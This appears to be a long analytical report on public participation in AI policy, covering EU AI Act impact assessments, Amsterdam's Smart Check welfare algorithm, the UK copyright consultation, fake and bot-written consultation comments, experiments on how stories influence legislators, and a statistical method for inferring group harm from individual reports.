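Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that help authorities decide who is entitled to benefits are on the high-risk list, so a new Smart Check would almost certainly need an assessment. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation must then notify a regulator of the results.

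The article does not require anyone to consult those groups. A recital, an explanatory passage without binding force of its own, says that organisations "could" involve their representatives where appropriate. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required organisations to involve representatives as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond, but this was dropped in negotiations with national governments. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

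The General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law, has a firmer written requirement. An organisation that carries out a data protection impact assessment must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", though the organisation itself judges, at least at first, when that is.

The Dutch human rights assessment (IAMA), which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021, comes closest to addressing the recipients' question. A team of officials examines an algorithm's purpose, data and use, and then tests it against fundamental rights. The team must consider whether the system infringes a right, how seriously, whether it would achieve its aim, whether a milder method would do, and whether the aim justifies the infringement. The question of whether to screen applicants at all belongs in this rights test. The assessment lists interest groups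 and citizens' panels as possible participants but does not require them. No general law obliges Dutch authorities to use the assessment, although members of parliament called for mandatory use in 2022.

Outsiders may struggle to find out how a team answered the IAMA's questions. Smart Check's register entry links to the data protection assessment but names the IAMA without linking to it. Bits of Freedom (2025) had to file freedom of information requests with ten Dutch municipalities to get the impact assessments and bias analyses of their algorithms.

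The strongest right to be heard in the Smart Check case came from welfare law. The Dutch Participation Act requires every municipality to have rules that let welfare recipients advise early on policy proposals, put items on the agenda, and get the information and support they need. The Participation Council existed to fulfil this kind of duty. The duty applies whether a proposal involves an algorithm or a new form, so a city cannot avoid it by arguing that its software is not AI.

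### How often participation changes anything

Nobody appears to have counted how often assessors consult affected people, and the available evidence comes from researchers who study participation and mostly want more of it. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that technology companies or hired auditors carry out most AI risk assessments and largely ignore public input. It adds that different groups rate the same risks quite differently, which is a reason to expect assessors to miss things.

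When affected people do take part, they typically join after others have set the problem, the criteria for success and the design, according to earlier reviews cited in *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), a Dutch study of healthcare. In Amsterdam, the question was already how to predict which applications deserved investigation by the time the recipients saw Smart Check. The city took much of their advice on variables, which fitted that question, but rejected their advice to stop, which fell outside it.

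The AIM researchers tried the reverse order with 13 women and non-binary people of colour. The participants first described their own experiences of healthcare, then wrote rules, then decided whether AI should play any part, and finally discussed the results with five municipal policy workers. They could refuse AI altogether, which the researchers would have counted as a valid result. The participants found the sessions substantive and wanted more of them. But the study wasn't designed to measure effects and didn't involve a particular system, so it can't show whether a city with a budget and a deadline would accept a refusal.

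Amsterdam now presents Smart Check as a success for participation. The city says on its research website that the recipients' advice led to changes before the pilot, and that politicians' concerns at the end "reflected" those of the Participation Council. The first claim is well supported. The second is true of bias, but the city council would have learned about bias from the test results anyway.

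### Tokenism, cost and unpaid work

The city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, two months after the Smart Check pilot ended. It cited an evaluation that had found the arrangement was not working properly, and it promised a new one (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The published decision does not mention Smart Check. Amsterdam had no standing council of welfare recipients for a year, though the city consulted welfare organisations in the meantime.

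Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for the Participation Council's successor. The new council has six to twelve members, ideally split equally between recipients and people from organisations, and the city's executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time. Advice is due within six weeks of a request, with one extension of up to four weeks, and the executive may ignore late advice. The Participation Council took about six months and three meetings to reach its view of Smart Check. Its former members cannot join the new council. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, which is fair, but the rule also excludes the recipients who had learned how a fraud model works.

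Critics of participation say that officials often invite people in order to legitimise a decision already made. The AIM study makes this criticism of much of the work described as participatory AI. Amsterdam's reply, in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, is that officials should state at the start what participants can influence and explain afterwards what they did with the advice, including when they did not follow it. This openness prevents disappointment but gives participants no more power, since officials can be clear that the main question is closed. A better safeguard is to ask the main question first. If the city had asked welfare recipients in 2019 whether it should predict who was worth investigating, it could have accepted their refusal with little difficulty.

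Cost is the usual reason for not consulting affected people. The same guidelines warn that a citizens' panel takes a lot of everyone's time and reaches few people, while a survey reaches many but gives them little influence. Barnett and colleagues propose a cheaper way to involve the public. They collected ordinary people's ideas for policies against harms from AI in the media, along with ratings of those policies, asked experts to estimate the costs, and had a language model judge how much harm each combination of policies would prevent. A computer then searched for good combinations under different weightings. It selected only a few cheap and popular policies when cost, public ratings and harm prevention counted equally, and many more when preventing harm came first. The method forces policymakers to state how much public opinion counts. But its estimates of harm prevented are a model's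 imitation of what people would say, and the researchers note that language models are worse at representing marginalised groups, the people an assessment most needs to hear from. They recommend using the method to narrow down options early, with people still making the decision.

Participation was a small part of Smart Check's cost. Under the 2025 rules, members of the new council can receive an expense allowance up to the tax-free limit for volunteers, which was €2,100 that year. Paying that to all 15 members of the old council would have cost €31,500 a year, less than the contract with Deloitte, which approved the project. Stopping in March 2022, as the recipients advised, would also have meant never testing the caseworkers properly, but a city could do that without building a model to replace them.

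The city places little value on the recipients' work. It pays them at most €210 a month to read technical documents and judge a statistical model alongside salaried officials and consultants. A higher fee could leave a recipient no better off, because Dutch benefits fall once she earns more than a set amount. The AIM researchers arranged their payments so that no participant lost benefits, and held the sessions in the participants' neighbourhood, with food. A government that writes the benefit rules could exempt such fees altogether, as Australia did with Robodebt compensation.

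## Creators' responses to the UK consultation on AI and copyright

In December 2024 the UK government proposed letting companies train AI models on copyright works, such as books, songs and photographs, unless the owner objected. Its consultation received 11,520 responses, 3% of which supported the proposal. The consultation had hundreds of times as many respondents as Amsterdam's Participation Council had members, but neither group was a representative sample.

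### Four options and two counts

A company that copies a work in the UK to train a model usually needs the owner's permission. British law has an exception for data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material), but only for non-commercial research. The consultation, which closed on 25 February 2025, offered four options. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave results only for the online survey, and its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the emailed responses.

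| Option | Online survey (10,110) | With emails (11,520) |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law alone | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Require licences in all cases, with more disclosure by developers | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Allow data mining for any purpose | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3. Allow it unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |

The government had promised that people would read every response without the help of AI. About 80 officials who work on intellectual property read roughly 144 responses each. They recorded the themes in each answer and whether it was positive or negative, then checked one another's work for consistency.

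In December 2025 officials wrote that the emails generally reflected the same views as the survey, but their later figures suggest a difference. Adding the 1,410 emails lowered support for option 1 from 88% to 81%, which implies that only about three in ten of the emails backed it and about as many backed leaving the law unchanged. This difference matters less than it seems because many supporters of option 1 were content with copyright law itself and wanted developers to disclose what they had used. About nine in ten respondents opposed any new exception, whether or not the emails are counted.

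### Campaigns and templates

More than 3,000 responses, just under a third by the government's count, repeated or adapted text that organisations had written for their supporters. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders in *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture and media committee, named Elton John and Paul McCartney among the critics in an interview with the authors' society ALCS, *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026). The campaign also reached Parliament during debates on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The resulting Act required ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment by March 2026.

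A template response can help a freelance illustrator make a legal point that she might not have the time or training to work out herself. One widely used template argued that opt-outs would hurt small creators most because they are "the least likely to reserve their rights". But a thousand copies of that sentence repeat the same argument and don't show how any of the senders earns a living.

Even if every template response backed option 1, removing them all would leave its support at between 72% and 74%, so the templates did not create the majority. The same correction isn't possible for people who heard of the consultation through the campaign and then wrote in their own words.

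### Why 81% is not a measure of public opinion

People chose for themselves whether to respond to the consultation. Polling companies instead select people at random, or try to imitate random selection, so that they can estimate what everyone else would have answered. A photographer who fears for her income has a strong reason to respond, whereas an office worker who might get a slightly better AI tool has almost none, and may never hear about the consultation. Collecting more responses doesn't fix this, because the error depends on who didn't respond. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but no such margin exists for the consultation's 11,520 volunteers. Officials acknowledged that the AI users who replied, such as researchers and museums, might not represent all the sectors that use AI.

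The count also gives every response the same weight. UK Music, which represents a whole industry, and techUK, which represents technology companies, each count as one response, as does a single songwriter. The UK had just under 6,000 AI firms in 2024. Even if all of them had backed option 3, the roughly 9,300 supporters of option 1 would have outnumbered them. So the government could have predicted which side would get more responses before it opened the consultation.

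### What the responses were good for

The responses showed how strongly creators felt, which polls measure badly. A poll might find that most people mildly favour licensing, which ministers could safely ignore. Thousands of people who will work through a technical survey are likely to keep campaigning, although responses based on a template are weaker evidence of this because they take less effort.

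The responses also exposed faults in the government's opt-out proposal. A creator can put a notice on her own website telling web crawlers (the programs that collect pages for AI companies) to stay away, but she can't easily control copies that other people post elsewhere. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group, called opting out "impossible" for someone with a large body of work. Respondents asked what would happen if only one co-author opted out. Lawyers at University College London asked whether an opt-out would have any effect after a company had copied the work. OpenAI objected that it would have to recheck its data before every training run.

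Creators predicted that few people would manage to opt out under option 3, which would make it much the same as option 2. Several developers predicted that so many would opt out that developers would still lack data, leaving them roughly where they were. These predictions can't both be right, but option 3, the compromise, fails under either one. Officials adopted this analysis in their report, and it would be just as sound if only one creator and one developer had responded.

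Individual creators reported that AI companies were hard to reach and that few licensing deals benefited them. However, the Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had already licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so. Performers described companies using old contracts to justify copying their voices. Their evidence helped persuade the government to explore a new right over a person's voice and likeness.

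### What creators have lost

The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites two surveys of creators. In one, from the Independent Society of Musicians, 99% said that AI companies had taken their work without consent. In the other, by an organisation that collects royalties for artists, 22% said their work had been used for training and 63% were unsure. Most creators can't know, because developers seldom publish lists of what they train on. The 99% figure probably measures belief, but the belief is reasonable, since developers have said that they could not train leading models without copyright material.

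Neither survey measured lost income, which could be missed licence fees or commissions lost to AI. The assessment counts about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 that involved British-owned content. The buyers were four American companies, and most of the sellers were large. HarperCollins reportedly arranged for Microsoft to pay authors $2,500 for each book. The terms of most deals are secret, and the prices a few buyers paid for selected works do not show what an ordinary illustrator would have earned if every developer had needed her permission.

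Official statistics are too broad to show how many commissions creators have lost to AI. The creative industries grew by 60% between 2010 and 2024, against 24% for the whole economy, but 42% of their output comes from software and computer services, a category that includes AI companies. Illustrators could lose half their income while the total kept rising. Researchers could instead track the earnings of a random sample of illustrators and translators, starting before 2022, when image generators and ChatGPT reached the public, and compare them with those of similar freelancers whose work AI can't yet do. The government has commissioned research on creative businesses and AI licensing, which may supply part of the answer.

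Even a good estimate of creators' losses would not settle which option to choose, because a change in British law might not reverse those losses. Officials knew of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre. If American courts keep allowing developers to train without a licence, a stricter rule on training in Britain would not apply to them. If American courts require licences, British creators will earn more even if Parliament does nothing. The assessment therefore described two scenarios and put no money value on the costs or benefits of any option. The Law Commission's assessment of its intimate image reforms had at least estimated the costs in money.

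### The developers' evidence

Developers argued that British law drives training abroad without protecting anyone. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said that models "will still be trained on UK data" whatever creators decide, and that Britain will miss the economic benefit. This is their strongest argument because they can accept that creators have a grievance and dispute only whether British copyright law can fix it. Creators answered that Parliament could apply British rules to any model sold in the country.

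The statistical evidence for the developers' case is weaker. Britain's share of the world's notable AI models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. Copyright law did not become stricter in that time, and Parliament loosened it slightly in 2014 by adding the research exception. The same law may have become a greater obstacle once models needed billions of texts, but energy prices and a shortage of computing power are also plausible causes. About a third of British AI start-ups were reportedly considering a move abroad. They mostly cited funding and access to a larger market, and regulation ranked lower.

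Interested parties paid for much of the rest of the evidence. A Public First study for Microsoft found that 19% of firms did some data mining, and that 39% of those firms, or about 7% of all firms, called legal risk a barrier to using more AI. The question covered every kind of legal risk. When the Office for National Statistics asked businesses specifically about copyright, about 1% said that legal risk was delaying or preventing their use of AI. The CCIA, a technology trade association, found that countries with flexible copyright laws attract more AI investment for their size, but officials noted that this does not prove causation. The sponsored surveys have much the same selection problem as the campaign letters, and the sponsor chooses the questions as well as the people.

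The largest figure in the assessment is the £55–140 billion that AI adoption might add to the economy in 2030. This figure covers the effect of AI as a whole, and officials could not say how much of it depends on copyright.

### How the government's position changed

On 18 March 2026 the government announced that a copyright exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred option. It cited the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence, and the pace of change in AI and in other countries' laws. More than 70 copyright cases about AI had reportedly begun in American courts. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, emphasised that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the proposal, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026).

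The majority persuaded the government to drop option 3 but not to adopt option 1. Officials feared that developers would withdraw their models from Britain if they had to license everything, and noted that Meta had kept a model out of the EU in 2024 because of uncertain regulation. They also admitted that the EU's transparency rules had not led to such withdrawals. Copyright law stays unchanged for now, which only 10% of respondents had asked for.

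The government promised further work on transparency, labels for AI-generated content, and copies of people's voices and faces. Progress has been slow. On 13 October 2026 Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister to ask who was now responsible for AI and copyright and when a consultation that had been due that summer would begin (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

In August the government had replied to Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which calls for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on. It said ministers would not change copyright law unless they were confident that the change was workable and would support creators, AI companies and the wider economy. That standard protected creators from option 3, but it also hinders the disclosure they want. Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules is fairly strong here, because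 nobody can estimate creators' losses without knowing whose work developers used, and a disclosure rule would produce that information. I think the gaps in the evidence justified dropping a broad exception but not delaying disclosure.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Response counts are even less useful when the responses are fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, including one supporting repeal in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. The New York Attorney General later found that 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

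A group funded by broadband companies spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each (WNKY, *NY AG*). It hired marketing firms to sign up supporters, but the firms made them up. Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, but investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud (Next TV, *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*). Most of the other fake comments supported net neutrality, and a 19-year-old student sent 7.7 million of them using software that invented names.

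A reader of the raw total would have learned mainly how much effort a few people had put in. Deleting the fakes would leave about four million comments, still from a self-selected group. Identifying the fakes also took nearly four years. The investigators needed tens of thousands of internal emails, bank records and invoices, which an agency that has to make a rule within months usually can't get.

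### AI-written submissions

Britain had a similar case in October 2023, when the health department consulted on smoking and disposable vapes. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore described the case in a study, which the University of Bath announced in *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). The department classified 90,835 of 118,756 responses as the work of bots and excluded them. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the proposed restrictions on disposable vapes, compared with about 19% if the bots had been included.

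The responses that press reports attributed to AI bots could have been produced without AI. They consisted only of ticked boxes, and nearly all of them answered the same three questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). That pattern made them easy to spot, though the researchers could not check the department's classification or find out who had sent them. Someone with a chatbot could now give each invented respondent a name, an opinion and a personal story, leaving officials without such a pattern to look for.

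A case in California shows how hard it is to prove whether public comments are genuine. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform, according to a *Los Angeles Times* story reprinted by Government Technology. The company's head denied using AI in this campaign (Canary Media, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*). The regulator's staff contacted about 175 of the listed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment (Planning Magazine). Such a small sample is consistent with a true share of false comments anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people surprised by the message may have been more likely to reply. The replies are good evidence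 that some comments were false, but they don't establish how many. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate.

Many AI-written submissions come from real people. In November 2026 a senior Labour Party caseworker told *The Guardian* that half of the emails her team received involved AI in some way, and that such emails had grown from a small number in 2024 to an overwhelming one (Kommersant, 2026). Researchers call this growth "agentic flooding". A chatbot lets someone who writes poor English, or who doesn't know which rule a benefits office has broken, send a clear complaint. This removes one of the barriers that keep harmed people from being heard. But officials take far longer to answer a letter than a chatbot takes to write one, and letters from unconnected people may sound alike because they were written with the same few chatbots.

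Inflated response numbers waste officials' time but do little other harm when officials are reading for arguments, because they can judge an objection to opt-outs without knowing who wrote it. Testimony is more vulnerable, because an illustrator's account of lost commissions has no value as evidence if the illustrator doesn't exist. The Californian regulator is considering checking that each sender is human, which would stop bots but not real people with invented stories. Asking for a cancelled contract or a series of invoices would be a better test, though it would deter some honest witnesses, especially those who fear losing their remaining clients.

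## Experiments on how legislators respond to stories and expert information

Politicians often credit witnesses with changing their minds, as Dick Durbin did when he explained the Senate's unanimous votes on children's safety. But nobody can rerun a hearing without its witnesses to see how the vote would change. Researchers can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning legislators to receive either a story or figures and comparing their responses. The main experiment of this kind on AI took place in late 2021.

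### Emails about AI to 7,300 legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University worked with a non-partisan think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story about AI, some offered expert information with fact sheets, and a control gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Some emails dealt with the economic and geopolitical side of AI and others with its social and ethical side. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar.

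Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, report that narratives raised legislators' engagement by 30% over the control email, and that expert information did equally well. They counted a legislator as engaged if she clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Social and ethical messages engaged legislators of both parties as much as economic ones. Legislators engaged more if their legislature had more staff and resources, or if their state had not yet passed a law on AI.

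The 30% is a relative increase. If 10% of the control group had responded, a 30% increase would mean 13% of the other groups did. Stories and expert information may also have differed modestly in their effect, even though the study found that they did equally well. If 2,400 legislators received each kind of message and 13% responded, a gap of less than about two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

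Probably few of the narratives resembled testimony. One was about growing competition between the United States and China and involved no injured person. Another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, but it came from the think tank rather than from Williams himself. Stories and fact sheets also did better than a plain description of the think tank by the same margin, so the gain may have come from saying anything concrete about AI.

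A click takes a few seconds, and an aide may have made it. It shows that a subject caught someone's interest, but not what the legislator concluded or how she would vote. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT existed, when few legislators had a record on AI to defend. Since the emails worked best in states without AI laws, the same emails would probably have less effect now that most states have considered chatbot bills.

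### Trials that measured opinions

Stories have done worse in trials that asked officials for their opinions. For *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021), Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues invited all 7,387 state legislators with a valid email address to take a survey on childcare, and analysed 623 responses. Legislators read nothing, a plain argument for public spending on childcare, a story about a Denver couple who could not find affordable care for their two children, or a shortened story with the argument.

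On a seven-point scale, legislators who read the story supported the policies 0.27 points less than those who had read nothing. That gap could be due to chance, but the result makes a gain of more than about 0.15 points unlikely. Readers of the story were also 0.36 points less likely to say they would discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them or ask for a briefing. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, and the researchers tested several outcomes, so the evidence that the story backfired is weaker than the evidence that it failed to persuade. Adding the story to the argument did not help either.

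The same story had raised support among the general public that autumn, but the increase had disappeared when researchers asked again later. Winett and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that legislators had already debated childcare and that they may distrust stories because they use them strategically themselves. The second explanation applies to hearings on any subject.

Local officials reacted similarly to a story about town planning. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, gave each of 331 elected officials one of four briefs on how zoning rules could reduce obesity. Of those who read the standard brief, 58.5% agreed that it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 31.7% of those who read a story-based brief. The difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the seven ratings the researchers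 compared. More readers of the story-based brief said it had affected them emotionally (39% against 26%), but that difference could be due to chance. Officials were about equally likely to say they would use each of the four briefs. Only about 4% of those invited finished the survey, and they may have liked data more than their colleagues did.

Ross Brownson, a co-author of the obesity trial, had run a similar trial in 2009 on breast cancer screening. He and his colleagues gave 291 legislators, legislative staff and executive officials in six states a brief that emphasised either data or a story, with figures for the state or the local area. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a systematic review, reports almost no difference overall, with an average likelihood of use between 3.3 and 3.4 out of 5 for every type of brief. But legislators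 rated the data brief with state figures most useful, while staff rated the story brief with state figures most useful. Staff often help choose witnesses and prepare questions, so stories may influence a hearing through them before any legislator hears one.

### The identifiable victim effect

People who expect stories to move legislators often cite the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one identified person than to many people described by statistics. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) tested it on 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. Each earned $5 for an unrelated survey and could then give some of it to Save the Children. Some read statistics about hunger in Africa, and others read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals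 than to statistics.

| Average donation | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| After the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson removed the extra sympathy for Rokia but did not increase sympathy for the others. In another of their experiments, people gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone, but $1.43 after reading about her along with the statistics. If legislators behaved the same way, a statistician on the panel would weaken a parent's testimony without making the committee care more about the children in the figures.

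FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to reproduce the effect, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as failed. In the original experiment, the type of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations. In the replication, the estimate was zero, with an upper bound of 0.3%. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 41 results from 22 earlier experiments. The average effect was weak, a correlation of 0.05, and fell to 0.002 after they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

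Another team repeated a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov with 1,835 Americans. Naming and picturing the victims made no difference to hypothetical donations, and neither did whether the story had one sick child or eight. The idea is still popular, and PsyPost's *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims*, a report on experiments with victims' names in the titles of laws, describes the effect as a general human tendency.

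These replications measured small donations by members of the public, so they do not prove that legislators are unmoved by testimony from a grieving father. They do remove the best-known scientific reason to expect one named victim to have more influence than statistics about a thousand victims.

### Attention or judgment

Stories may mainly attract officials' attention, which would explain why they got legislators to click on emails about AI but did not make officials think better of a childcare or zoning policy. This explanation is tentative because the trials also differed in topic, and legislators had more reason to be curious about a new issue such as AI in 2021.

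Studies of the public have found a slightly different pattern. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a 2015 meta-analysis of health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on what people intended to do. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, likewise found that narratives raised people's intentions and their sense of risk. But the health findings may not apply to legislators, because health campaigns try to change people's own behaviour and legislators decide what everyone else must do. In the childcare trial, the story lowered legislators' intention to act.

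The officials in these trials read the stories, whereas a committee hears them. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found a small overall effect (r = 0.063). Audio and video narratives had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. A trial that uses a 671-word text may therefore underestimate the effect of a father reading out his son's last messages.

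Legislators may respond to who is speaking as much as to what they say. In *Contacting your legislator?*, Bergan reports that emails from constituents raised New Hampshire legislators' support for smoke-free workplaces by an estimated 20 percentage points on critical votes. This is the only result here that concerns votes. But a legislator can learn from a constituent's email that a voter cares, whether or not the email contains a story. A witness from the legislator's own district could have the same influence, while an equally harmed witness from elsewhere might not.

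### Do stories displace statistics?

The American trials provide little evidence that stories make officials disregard figures. Local officials who read a brief combining stories with clearly presented risk figures gave its case a rating between those for the standard brief and the story brief. In survey experiments in Chile, however, elected officials consistently ignored statistics and relied more on individual cases. The results may differ because of the topics, the countries or the form of the questions, and no experiment has used the same materials in both countries.

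Politicians can misjudge statistics too. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave less weight to unrepresentative samples and imprecise estimates, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the claimed effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence. Replacing a witness with a dramatic figure from a campaign's own survey could therefore leave a committee no better informed.

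Stories may also be harder to correct than numbers. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people online to judge imaginary companies. Participants saw one analyst's verdict on a company, sometimes with a short story supporting it. Some then learned that the verdict was about a different company and so was irrelevant. After this correction, the judgments of people who had seen only the verdict were off by about one percentage point, while those of people who had also read or watched a story were off by 4.2 points. Neutral stories had no such effect. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

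A committee's written correction a week later may not fully undo the effect of a witness's mistake. But the shift was small, at four points out of 100, and the comparison was with one analyst's opinion rather than a representative survey.

### Vivid and diffuse harms

A wrongful arrest has an obvious victim, but other harms are spread thinly over many people, as when hiring software slightly lowers every older applicant's chance of an interview. The Schiffs' email experiment comes closest to comparing the two kinds of harm, and legislators responded as readily to economic and geopolitical messages as to social ones. But competition with China is easier to tell as a story than a slightly lower chance of an interview, because it is a rivalry between two countries.

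Attempts to make diffuse harms vivid have had mixed results with the public. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), researchers gave 1,654 people either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from an imagined person or child of the future. The letters changed support for climate policy by 0.05 points or less on a seven-point scale and did not increase donations. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), 1,007 American adults read or wrote different kinds of stories. Some spent about six minutes using an AI tool to write about an imagined 14-month delay to their own specialist appointment, caused by cuts to research training. According to the paper's subtitle, such exercises make distant policy risks feel close. However, people who feel close to a risk may not support a measure against it, and these invented accounts are not testimony.

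### Experiments nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned legislators to hear a harmed person speak, in a hearing or on video, and then recorded their votes. None appears to have tested whether the order of witnesses matters, or whether questioning changes the effect of an account. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) reports on a November 2025 experiment with 1,713 local policymakers, but it studied how they weigh research evidence when deciding whether to expand a policy.

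In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each member, so he could see how a briefing changed a legislator's position. Researchers could use the same design to test testimony by adding a video of an affected person to half of the briefings and the same facts in writing to the other half.

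That would give about 300 briefings, 150 of each kind. If about half the legislators supported a typical bill, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more. It would probably detect an effect as large as that of the New Hampshire emails. The meta-analyses suggest a smaller effect is more likely, and detecting one would take several legislatures.

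## Statistical methods for drawing conclusions from individual reports

Policymakers can't work out from individual reports alone how many people a system has harmed, because that requires knowing the reporting rate. They may still be able to learn whether the system harms one group more often than others, which takes less information. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, by Jessica Dai and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presents a method for doing this. Policymakers must know what share of the people exposed to the system belongs to each group, and must assume a limit on how much more readily one group reports than another.

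### The relative-risk bound

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans, and applicants who think it refused them unfairly can report this to a charity. Applicants under 25 make up 20% of all applicants but send 35% of the reports, so they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Either the software treats them unfairly more often, or they are more likely to report a refusal they think is unfair, or both.

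Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability, helps to separate the two explanations. It gives

P(group | report) ÷ P(group) = P(report | group) ÷ P(report)

The left side is 35% divided by 20%. The right side compares how often a young applicant reports with how often the average applicant does, so young applicants must report 1.75 times as often as average. How often people report depends on how often the software harms them and how many reports they send per harm. The right side therefore splits into two factors:

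over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If a group is over-represented among reports by a factor of at least β, and its relative reporting is at most b, its relative risk is at least β/b. In the researchers' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.4, which means the system harms the group at least 40% more often than average.

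Counting people gives the same result. Suppose the bank unfairly refuses 500 of its 10,000 applicants (5%), and the charity receives 100 reports, or 0.2 per unfair refusal. The 2,000 young applicants send 35 of the reports. If they send 0.25 reports per unfair refusal, 1.25 times the average, then their 35 reports correspond to 140 unfair refusals. That is 7% of young applicants, or 1.4 times the overall rate.

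The formula does not depend on the overall reporting rate, so it applies whether one harmed applicant in five reports or one in five thousand, provided the groups do not differ too much. Individual reports don't have to be true either, because the number of reports per harm includes mistaken ones. A group that makes many mistaken reports has a higher relative reporting figure, and b has to be large enough to cover it.

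### When the bound fails

Suppose a campaign encourages young applicants to come forward, and they then send twice as many reports per harm as the average applicant. Then b is 2, and the bound falls to 1.75/2, or 0.875. In the example, 35 reports at 0.4 per harm imply about 88 unfair refusals, a rate of 4.4%, which is below average. When the bound is below 1, we can't conclude whether the group's risk is above or below average.

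The Human Line Project reaches people through its own website and support group, and the accounts it collects don't show which kinds of people it reaches most easily. Researchers can sometimes use other evidence to estimate how reporting rates differ between groups. In New York, for example, several residents may report the same fallen tree, and the number of repeat reports indicates how readily a neighbourhood complains. This method is hard to apply to a refused loan, which normally only one person can report.

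An official who can't estimate b, how readily a group complains relative to the average, can still calculate how large it would have to be to fully explain the group's over-representation in the reports. If young applicants are over-represented by a factor of 1.75, b would have to be 1.75. The official can then consider whether young applicants could plausibly complain 75% more readily than average, and look for a campaign or news story that might have caused them to.

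The method can also miss a group that the system harms more than others. If people who speak the official language poorly send a tenth as many reports per harm as the average person, the software would have to harm them ten times as often before they reached their proportional share of the reports. The bound still holds in such a case, but the test will probably never raise an alarm. It also won't detect a fault that harms every group equally.

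### Why the test has to be sequential

Reports arrive one at a time, and officials want to detect problems as early as possible. An official who runs an ordinary statistical test once can set the chance of a false alarm at 5%. If she repeats the test as reports accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% after ten tests and about 37% after a hundred. If she tests after every report and never stops, she will eventually get a false alarm even if the system treats everyone alike.

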